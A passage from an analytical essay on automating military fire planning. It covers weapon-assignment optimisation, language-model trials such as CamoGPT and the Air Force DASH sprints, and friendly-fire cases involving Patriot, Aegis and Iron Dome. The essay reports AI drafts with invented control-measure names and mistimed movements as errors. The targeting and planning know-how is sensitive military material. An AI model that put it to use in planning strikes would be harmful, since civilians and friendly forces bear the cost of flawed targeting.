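A fire plan also has to set when each gun fires. Suppose the brigade at the river plans two hours of fire minute by minute. Eighteen howitzers, five targets and 120 minutes give 10,800 yes-or-no choices, compared with 160,000 in the problem that took half a second to solve.

Planners can write many of the other requirements as conditions on these choices. If a helicopter will cross the line of fire between 06:10 and 06:20, the guns on that line may not fire in those minutes, which leaves the computer fewer options. For the smoke screen, at least six guns must fire smoke in every minute of the crossing. For the infantry, no shell may fall on the trenches after the leading soldiers come within a set distance of them.

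The basic formula makes the computer use all its ammunition, because an extra shot always lowers the expected surviving value at least slightly. In the staged tests, the computer used up all its weapons by the end if any target was still standing. The commander at the river wants half the ammunition left at noon, so her staff would have to add that as a limit. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used instead, but then somebody has to decide how much target value a shell is worth.

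Extra conditions may slow the computer down. Pytlak and colleagues found the fastest method much harder to extend than a slightly slower one that replaces the curves in the formula with straight lines. The slower method still solved the problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets in 0.87 seconds. Conditions that link many guns and minutes could make the problem harder than the number of choices suggests, and benchmark results for plain assignment cannot rule this out. If time runs out, though, the staff can use the best plan the computer has found. People also have trouble keeping track of 18 guns over two hours, so the difficulty of the computation is little reason to prefer them.

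### What the planner does not know

The formula requires the chance of a hit for every weapon and target, and the staff can only guess that chance when a target is hidden or moving. In the earlier example with three weapons, the target worth 10 might be the howitzer battery behind the wood, with an even chance that it has left since a drone last saw it.

A careless planner might account for the chance that the battery has gone by halving the hit chance at the wood from 0.7 to 0.35. The formula would then still recommend two shots at the wood and one at the other target. But it treats each shot as an independent chance, when both shots at the wood will miss if the battery has gone. Once the calculation includes this, the recommended plan leaves an expected target value of 7.25 intact, while one shot at the wood and two at the other target leave 7.04, which is better. The solver computes correctly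 in both cases, and the error comes from how the planner set up the problem.

Better arithmetic saves only 0.21 here. If a drone finds the battery before the brigade fires, and the battery is still in range, the staff is back to the original problem and can expect only 2.7 to survive. A faster solver could not achieve this, because it only finds the best plan for what the staff already knows. Software can calculate how much another look would be worth and recommend where to send the drone, but the drone still has to go there and see something.

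When information is uncertain, people have an advantage over software if they know things it does not. Otherwise, a human staff has the same gaps in its knowledge. A scout, for example, may have heard engines behind the wood at dusk and mentioned it only over the radio. This advantage shrinks as more of these reports reach the software.

An enemy who reacts is harder to plan against than a target that moves at random. Bertsekas and colleagues assumed that the defender knew exactly how many missiles the attacker had left and that the attacks were random. A real attacker hides how many missiles he has and chooses targets based on what he expects the defender to do.

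Suppose the battery can fire on the crossing from behind the wood, where it would do 10 units of harm, or from a quarry, where it would do 6. The brigade has rockets for one strike, which has a 0.7 chance of stopping the battery if aimed at the right place. If the brigade always strikes the wood, an enemy who has noticed this will use the quarry and do 6 units of harm. If the brigade chooses at random, with a 73% chance of striking the wood, the expected harm is about 4.9 wherever the battery goes.

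A computer can work out this mixture immediately if it knows that the enemy has two possible positions and how much harm he could do from each. The enemy will try to conceal both facts. He may also have aims the planner has not thought of, such as drawing the rockets away from a larger attack elsewhere. Researchers have modelled weapon assignment as a game between two sides, but Pytlak and colleagues object that solving such models requires simplifications far removed from real planning. The search can also become too large when each side has many possible moves and reactions, so computing power is a limit. But a faster computer would still rely on a guess about what the enemy can do and what he wants.

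### What the plan is supposed to achieve

A planner with perfect information would still need to know the goal. Suppose an enemy fires two missiles at each of two towns, and any missile that gets through destroys its town. The defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success. If the goal is to destroy missiles, and all four have the same value, it makes no difference which two the defender shoots at. But if the goal is to save towns, the defender should use both interceptors on the missiles heading for the same town, which then has a 49 per cent chance of surviving. Shooting at one missile heading for each town would lose both towns, because a second missile would still reach each one.

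Hosein and Athans call the second approach preferential defence, because the defender deliberately leaves some places unprotected to save others. A computer will choose it only if people have told it to save towns instead of destroying missiles. Aiming to save towns also makes the computation harder and requires the defender to know where each missile will land. Somebody must also accept that the computer will leave one town undefended.

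The formula requires a separate value for each target, but in the river crossing the observation post directs the howitzers, so the value of striking either depends on what happens to the other. To describe the commander's wishes completely, planners would need to give a value to every possible set of surviving targets. There are 32 such sets for five targets and more than a million for twenty. A computer could search through a million values, but no staff could supply them, so planners have to simplify and check whether the results are sensible.

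Some aims are difficult to express as numbers. Suppose the command post in the farmhouse is worth 6, and a guided round has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, so firing gains 4.2. The round also has a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting the clinic. If the staff sets the harm of hitting the clinic at 1,000, the expected harm is 5, more than the gain, and the computer recommends against firing. At 800, the expected harm is 4 and the computer recommends firing. Few officers could justify choosing 800 over 1,000. The staff could forbid any risk to the clinic, but that would also rule out a strike with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, however many soldiers the strike might save.

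An advocate of automation can answer that commanders already make such trades without writing them down. A commander who approves the strike has accepted some risk to the clinic in exchange for some military gain. Putting a number on that trade would make her judgement easier to examine and more consistent from day to day. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people avoid the problem, but someone with the authority to set the number still has to choose it and take responsibility for it.

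Fast solvers make this easier, because a staff can try many values and see when the plan changes. In the first example, the best plan puts two weapons on the first target and one on the second whenever the second target's value is between 0.9 and 10. The commander does not have to decide whether the second target is worth 6 or 7, only whether it matters more than the first. At half a second per run, a computer could test 7,200 sets of values in an hour and show her the few judgements that affect the plan.

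Language models might reduce the work further by taking instructions in ordinary words. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed. In a simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets. At intervals the model received distances, closing speeds, threat levels and site priorities, and it returned a list matching interceptors to targets. Each answer took one or two seconds. The interceptors stopped every target, and standard algorithms did about as well.

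The result is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a single scenario, in which the targets did not manoeuvre. A standard method could supply the first assignment, and the model's instructions were to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a model that merely repeated a good starting list might have done well. A standard solver also took over if the model kept giving unusable answers.

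Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to set weights for distance, speed and priority. But people still rated the threats and the sites, and the sample instructions give the three sites priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The lack of explicit weights also makes it harder to find out how the model weighed one consideration against another. A newer model could probably suggest the priorities itself from the commander's written intent, but she would then have to check whether they match what she meant.

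Her guidance may also be impossible to follow in full. Suppose no plan would let the brigade take the ridge by noon and meet her conditions on the bridge, the town and the ammunition. A solver could establish this within its model of the battle and calculate that the brigade would need, for example, another hour or another 200 shells. It could not determine whether she would rather arrive late or run short of ammunition unless she had already said which mattered more.

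## How well machines draft fire plans

A language model can draft a whole plan from the papers a staff already uses, whereas a solver for weapon assignment needs people to turn the battle into numbers first. Since 2025 the American armed forces have held several trials comparing machine-made plans with officers' work. The software was much faster in every trial that measured speed. The evidence about quality is weaker, because the units that ran the trials published few figures and mostly judged the results themselves.

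### An artillery brigade's test of CamoGPT

The trial closest to ordinary fire planning took place in May 2025 during Swift Response, an exercise in Europe. The 41st Field Artillery Brigade, an American unit stationed in Germany, tried CamoGPT, a language model that the Army's AI centre developed for the military's secret network. Maxwell, Roger and Davis report in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* that, during a five-day training cycle, planners gave it the enemy's expected positions, the list of high-payoff targets, the reconnaissance plan, ammunition forecasts and the intended movements of friendly troops. In under five minutes CamoGPT produced several courses of action, with the targets ranked by priority, an explanation of the sequence of strikes, a list of the reconnaissance that the strikes depended on and a forecast of when the guns would need more ammunition.

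The drafts helped the staff check their own work. They revealed places that nobody was watching, flaws in the order of strikes and points at which supplies would run short, which a hurried staff might miss. But CamoGPT could not analyse terrain, processed poorly structured documents badly and lacked the judgement to interpret the commander's intent. Its plans were also weak on deception and on coordinating fires with troop movements.

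Those weaknesses cover much of what made the river crossing difficult. A model with the same faults could have put the five targets in a sensible order and still shifted the guns off the trenches too early. It might also have missed that a rocket strike at 03:00 would warn the enemy. The planners made one of the hardest judgements before CamoGPT started, when they supplied the list of high-payoff targets.

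Maxwell and colleagues do not report how many plans they compared, how anyone scored them or how long the human planners took. Maxwell commanded the brigade, and his co-authors were artillery officers, one of whom had served on its staff. No outsider seems to have assessed the plans, and nobody tested them against an enemy. The officers wanted the project to continue, so their list of failures is probably more reliable than their praise. Their article supports the modest conclusion that a language model from early 2025 could quickly turn well-prepared staff documents into a plausible draft.

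They planned a second test for October 2025 at Avenger Triad, a command post exercise of V Corps, the brigade's parent headquarters. The new version was supposed to cover electronic warfare and space as well as guns, and to work with the Army's artillery software. V Corps does not appear to have published the results. DVIDS's *Avenger Triad ’25* describes targeting practice but gives no result for CamoGPT. In DVIDS's *Avenger Triad 25 Concludes, Validating Allied Interoperability for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a NATO general said that AI-supported tools speed up planning, but he was talking about supply.

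An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) in January that the service had no plans to shut CamoGPT down. By March, according to *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), the same brigade was using another system, Project Talon, which recommends targets from many sources of data and leaves the final decision to a soldier. V Corps has released no figures on the quality of those recommendations either.

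### The Air Force's planning sprints

The U.S. Air Force has published more numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies write software alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The problems mostly concern air warfare, but they include choosing a weapon for each target and arranging the support it needs, which are also central to a fire plan.

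The two sprints with the most useful results took place in July and September 2025. The table combines figures from two articles by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley works for the Air Force wing that runs the laboratory.

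| | July: choose a weapon for a known target | September: draft a course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Usable plans, people | No percentage published | 48% |
| Usable plans, software | About as accurate as people; 70% for one company's tool | 97% for the best tool |

In July two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those 300 were valid, 90 would still be bad, and no officer could read the whole list. The tools therefore ranked their suggestions and often included reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A commander would need to know how often the first few suggestions were sound, but the published results do not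 include that figure.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who represented his service on the team behind the sprints, described software that had matched a target with a heat-seeking weapon even though clouds would have blocked the weapon's view. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reported that tools also made poor choices because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. Both faults are easy to fix once someone notices them, and changing one algorithm would have raised the 70 per cent tool above 90. They also show how a plan can fail when the software lacks information that every planner knows but nobody thought to record.

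The September result looks much more impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with people in general. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team, or say who judged the plans or how many there were. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The participants' knowledge was mostly of air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The organisers also deliberately put them under time pressure.

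Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data beforehand. Unlike the software, people forgot parts of it. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written passages so that its program could process them. Nobody would have time to do that if an enemy attacked at short notice.

The score of 48 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would perform with two days to plan a river crossing. It is more relevant to the same staff at 05:50, when the howitzers turn up in a schoolyard and tired officers have minutes to deal with a problem they did not expect. The conditions that made the contest unfair to people are common in battle, so the result is better evidence for using software during the fight than for letting it write the first plan.

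People also need only one good plan. If a team produces three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being usable, at least one will be usable 86 per cent of the time. The commander still has to recognise a usable option, and a score for the average option does not measure that skill.

Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists between a problem and an executable plan. If software did every step as well as the best tool did this one, and its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about two-thirds of its plans would have no mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

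In a larger experiment in May 2026, software from different companies identified what was in the area, matched weapons and other means to it, and then drafted courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain says the team finished five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had previously needed for one. Linking the steps could have shown whether errors build up from one to the next, but the Air Force was still analysing the data and did not say what share of the plans were usable.

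The next sprint, in July 2026, added rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley gives no quality figures for it in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said in the same article that the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A fire plan contains many such problems, and assessors will find it harder to label their solutions simply valid or invalid.

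### Army trials in 2026

In April 2026 a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools into a training battle against the resident opposing force at Fort Polk in Louisiana. The staff used the tools for almost everything except devising the plan. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," so they are not good at developing courses of action. General Lozano had made a similar complaint to Defense One eight months earlier.

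Three of Bell's staff officers gave a different reason in an article for the Modern War Institute. They believe that choosing the decisive part of an operation, authorising fires and accepting risk belong to command, however good the software becomes. Their plans officer worked out the concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer, then described it aloud for 20 minutes. Half an hour later, software had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.

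A model that handled maps well would resolve Bell's objection but not theirs. Neither account describes the staff examining and rejecting a machine-made course of action during the battle, so the brigade's experience is better evidence of what its officers wanted to keep for themselves than of what the models could do.

The brigade saved a lot of time. It produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, and its battalions had their own ready 72 hours ahead of time. Bell said this gave them time to rehearse and add obstacles, and their defence held. But no similar brigade fought the same battle without AI, so nobody can say how much of that success came from the software.

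The staff also caught serious errors in the drafts:

- wrong names for units
- phase lines, which mark stages of an advance on the map, in reverse order
- invented names for boundaries and other control measures
- movement times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes

In the river crossing, a half-hour error could use up half the smoke before the first boat entered the water. The officers do not say how often such errors occurred. They were well placed to find them because they had devised the plan and knew what the order should contain. A staff reading a plan that software had devised would lack that advantage.

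The brigade's executive officer had more success using AI as a critic. He asked it for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the fires if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to the meeting where the staff coordinated its plan. The 41st Brigade had also found CamoGPT good at exposing gaps. Because two units with different tools and tasks reached the same view, this is one of the better-supported findings about AI in planning. A bad suggestion also wastes only a few minutes when AI is used this way.

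*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons between a full staff and a small team with AI. Mission analysis comes before the choice of a plan and establishes the tasks, the limits and what the enemy may do. At the Army's staff college, 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way, while two students used AI agents. The larger group took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents.

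The AI briefing reached 60 per cent equivalence to the students' briefing by Weist and Kepley's measure, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. It reached 30 per cent on the intelligence section, which depends heavily on maps. The scale treats the students' briefing as the right answer, so the AI could not score above 100 per cent by doing better, although Weist and Kepley thought it stated the problem and the mission more clearly than the students did. The experiment had only one team on each side, and its agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since replaced with far more capable models.

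Judging the enemy's intentions is harder to test. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group at the same college that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's Claude to help. The group received 40 reports, one after another, and had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 per cent and another 30 to 35 per cent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment that pointed to the second plan.

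Their disagreement was useful for teaching, because each side had to defend its reading of the reports. But Noll and McConnell do not say which plan the exercise's designers had chosen, so readers cannot tell whether Claude or the students judged the bridges better. The exercise also had no comparison group working without AI.

Army researchers are working on the spatial problem that Bell described. Their experimental planner, COA-GPT, lets officers at several headquarters draw on a shared map to show AI agents what they want. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes how COA-GPT was used in a large experiment in California in July, but reports no measurements of the plans. The programme's manager considers communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. This was also one of CamoGPT's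 failures a year earlier.

A fair trial would give the same orders to several experienced staffs, some with software and some without, and to software working alone. Outside assessors would judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. The organisers would then play each plan many times against an opponent who reacts, and count losses, ammunition, civilian harm and whether the brigade reached its objective. No published trial comes close to this. The software might do much better with current models than it did in 2025. Neither the older failures nor the 97 per cent score is a good basis for judging whether machines can plan fires.

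### Planning software in service

Armies already use software for parts of fire planning. The U.S. Army's main artillery program, AFATDS, entered service in 1995 and helps staffs plan, coordinate and carry out fires, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A divisional artillery commander said it had worked well in fairly static campaigns against insurgents, but doubted it could keep up with a faster war. The Army's newer artillery execution suite is meant to be quicker.

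Maven Smart System does more of the work that comes before a fire mission. It searches video for vehicles and other objects and puts friendly forces and possible threats on one map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such software can give a corps fires officer a list of likely threats, an order in which to engage them and suggestions for which unit should fire.

In 2022, a team of 20 at the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The corps had needed practice, since its first experiment in 2020 went rather badly. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least ten rounds of trials since then. The 1,000 targets in the headline are for a single hour, so 20 people dividing them equally would each have 72 seconds per target.

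The ratio of 100 to one is good evidence that a corps can process targets with far fewer people, but the exact figure deserves little weight. The two teams worked 19 years apart, and sensors, networks and weapons improved in that time as well as software. The ratio also measures only how much work the teams got through, not how many targets were correct or how many civilians the strikes would have harmed.

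Maven has nevertheless spread quickly. By early 2026, every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences for it. According to press reports, it helped sustain the pace of strikes in that year's war with Iran, in which American forces also hit the girls' school. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote during the war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when.

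The quality of such software depends heavily on preparation. A V Corps analyst quoted in *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) warned that AI systems that do not match how a unit works risk producing inconsistent or "not actionable" results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two related jobs, supplying artillery with ammunition and planning air strikes, and concluded that access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the information sits in slides and spreadsheets that each unit formats in its own way. This fits the trials, where CamoGPT struggled with untidy documents and the best DASH tool had the most carefully prepared data.

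Israel's Fire Factory comes closer to writing a whole plan, though for aircraft instead of guns. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that it takes targets the military has already approved, calculates how much ammunition each needs, ranks them, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli official said that people examine and approve each target and each raid plan. A colonel told Bloomberg that work that used to take hours now took minutes, plus a few more for human review. The reported use shows that a military trusts software with this work, but Israel has not published figures on how often reviewers change a schedule or how the schedules compare with those of human planners.

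Other software, such as ASTARTE, deals with clearance of fires. ASTARTE came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Lieber Institute discusses it alongside Maven. In the river crossing, it could warn that the helicopter route crosses the path of the shells and suggest another route or a later firing time. A person would still have to decide whether the wounded or the infantry should wait.

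| Software | What it produces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| CamoGPT, in the 2025 trial | Draft courses of action | The target list beforehand; terrain, deception and timing with the troops; which plan to use |
| DASH tools, in trials | Ranked weapons or courses of action | Which option to recommend, and whether to carry it out |
| Project Talon | Recommended targets | Whether to strike each target |
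| Maven | A shared map, possible targets, suggested firing units | What to strike, when and with what |
| Fire Factory | Ammunition loads, assignments and a schedule | Each target beforehand, and the finished raid plan |
| ASTARTE | Warnings of conflicts in the air and ways around them | Who moves or waits, and how much risk to accept |

With Fire Factory, people approve the targets at the start and the finished plan at the end. The software does the calculations in between, and these include choices about risk. If a machine scheduled the river crossing, it would have to divide 18 guns between smoke for the boats and fire on the trenches. A commander who saw only the finished timetable might not realise that splitting the guns differently would have protected the first boats better but left the infantry more exposed on the ridge.

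## How reliable automated interception has been

Automated interception has been in service for more than forty years, long enough to test the premise that a machine can safely be given the job of shooting down incoming fire. Planning software is too new for anyone to know how often it fails in war.

A defence can fail by missing the projectile or by shooting at the wrong target. Armies and manufacturers publish interception rates, but wrong targets matter more in deciding whether to let a system fire on its own. If a shell gets past the gun, the people under it are usually no worse off than if there had been no gun, but a system that shoots down an airliner kills people who were otherwise in no danger.

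### C-RAM and Iron Dome

Most of the American figures for C-RAM come from the people who ran it. The figure of 100 intercepts that Rider reported in 2008 came from the programme director, who did not say how often the guns had fired and missed. Dividing 100 intercepts by 1,500 warnings would not give a success rate, because many bases had alarms but no guns. In 2006 seven bases in Iraq had the warning system and one of them had guns, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office. Its summary calls sensing, warning and interception "very effective" in reducing casualties. It gives no numbers, and the detailed part credits only sensing and warning, so at that stage the alarms probably saved more people than the guns did.

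Writers usually repeat a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent. StrategyPage (2016), a military news site, gives this figure for rockets and mortar shells within range of the gun, but names no source. It also dates the first C-RAM in Iraq to late 2006, more than a year after the official date. The rate is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to rely on. Even at that rate, the gun doesn't make a base safe. If ten rounds arrive and the gun has an independent 75 per cent chance of stopping each, it stops all ten only about 6 per cent of the time, so soldiers still have to run for the bunkers.

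There is less information about hitting the wrong targets, but it is more encouraging. The programme director told Rider that the system had automatically aborted some engagements because its shells might have endangered friendly aircraft. He did not say how many, or whether all of those aircraft had been in danger. There seem to be no reports of a land-based C-RAM gun shooting down a friendly aircraft.

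The naval version of the gun has a worse history. In 1991 a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both airmen survived.

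The land version fires self-destructing shells, which reduce the danger from falling ammunition, and StrategyPage says the fragments are generally too small to hurt anyone. But if one shell in a hundred failed to self-destruct, a burst of 250 would drop two or three live shells on the neighbourhood. The Army does not appear to have published the actual failure rate or the number of injuries or false alarms.

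Israel's military has made much bolder claims for Iron Dome, putting its success rate at about 85 per cent in the fighting of November 2012 and about 90 per cent in the summer of 2014. Both rates exclude rockets that the system did not try to intercept because they were heading for open ground. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videos of the 2012 engagements and argued that most interceptors approached at angles from which they were unlikely to destroy a warhead. He put the true rate at 10 per cent or less. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, used data on casualties and damage to estimate rates that were also lower than the official ones, especially for 2012.

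Defenders of the system point to how few Israelis the rockets killed. The low death toll is fair evidence that the defence as a whole worked, but it does not show how much the interceptors contributed compared with the sirens and shelters. Defenders and critics may also count interceptions differently, since an interceptor can knock a rocket off course without destroying its warhead. Israel has not released the engagement data that would settle the dispute.

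Iron Dome has also fired when it should not have. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which the military blamed on oversensitive settings. In May 2021 it shot down one of Israel's own drones. In August 2024 an Israeli sailor died off the northern coast, apparently after fragments of an interceptor hit his patrol boat. These mistakes are serious but few compared with the thousands of rockets that Iron Dome has engaged. The worst accidents in air defence have involved larger systems and crewed aircraft.

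### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air defence system, then new to combat. Its captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's fighters also used, and he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

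The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the data Aegis collected were accurate and showed the airliner climbing. But in the half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a member of his crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others on watch believed this too. The crew had also labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter because a sailor had picked up a military identification signal. That signal may have come from another aircraft, because the sailor had pointed his equipment at the airfield and would have had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner.

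The investigation could not explain the false report of a descent. Bode and Watts suggest that the display contributed. Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's track number with the one the frigate *Sides* was using, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. The investigators thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported.

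Aegis could not have made the decision for the crew, although someone who favours automation could say that the machine was right and the people were wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. A program that fired at every unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship from that airfield would have killed the same passengers. The crew of the *Sides*, which had no Aegis but received the same radar data, held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

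Crowe thought that Rogers had acted reasonably and that the altitude report had probably made no difference. He was reviewing his own service's conduct, and he had already told the public, incorrectly, that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

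### Patriot in 2003

In the *Vincennes* case, people made the fatal error. Automation played a much larger role during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot can work with a human in the loop or, in its automatic mode, on the loop. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies there, so Safeguard rarely had to tell friend from enemy. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, calls its software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley's warnings the following year had no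 effect.

Patriot did well against missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. An Army general said that it had hit all nine missiles it engaged but that the data were not yet public (Government Executive, *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war*, 2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted eight successes and a probable ninth. It added that the missiles were fairly slow and, unlike some in 1991, did not break up in flight.

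The Tornado was returning from a mission in March when a Patriot classified it as a radar-homing missile. The battery was allowed to fire in self-defence. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The crew had learned to trust the software, and they let the engagement go ahead.

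Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could still have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

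In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American aircraft. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy one and bombed its radar, Fox News reported.

The Defense Science Board found three main faults. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF), which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, performed very poorly. The air defence systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine missile engagements and about 41,000 allied flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

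A small error rate can do great harm when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose a system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, which is 18 per cent of engagements but only about one aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

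The crews had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported Postol's point that Iraq's air force was not flying, so Patriot had no reason to fire at any aircraft. A rule against shooting at aircraft would not have saved either crew, because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war and in both cases had labelled its target a missile. This is a difficulty for the argument from narrowness, because a commander can limit a machine to missiles only as well as the machine can recognise them.

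### The Red Sea in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile hit a jet, whose two airmen ejected safely. The other passed within one or two aircraft lengths of its target. The ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing that night.

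The *Gettysburg* also used Aegis, but this time both the equipment and the crew were at fault. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the accident.

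Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The captain ordered the crew to fire. Someone radioed the ship asking the crew to stop shooting, but the watch officer responsible for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending.

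The investigation judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup from the crew and a lack of cohesion, but omits the technical faults, which gives the impression that only people failed. People still had a chance to prevent the incident, because anyone who knew that the IFF was broken would have had good reason to doubt the label "unknown".

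### Kuwait in 2026

Three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six airmen survived. In the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Many readers would have taken this to mean a missile battery, perhaps an automated one.

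A day later that was no longer the leading theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times, had reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

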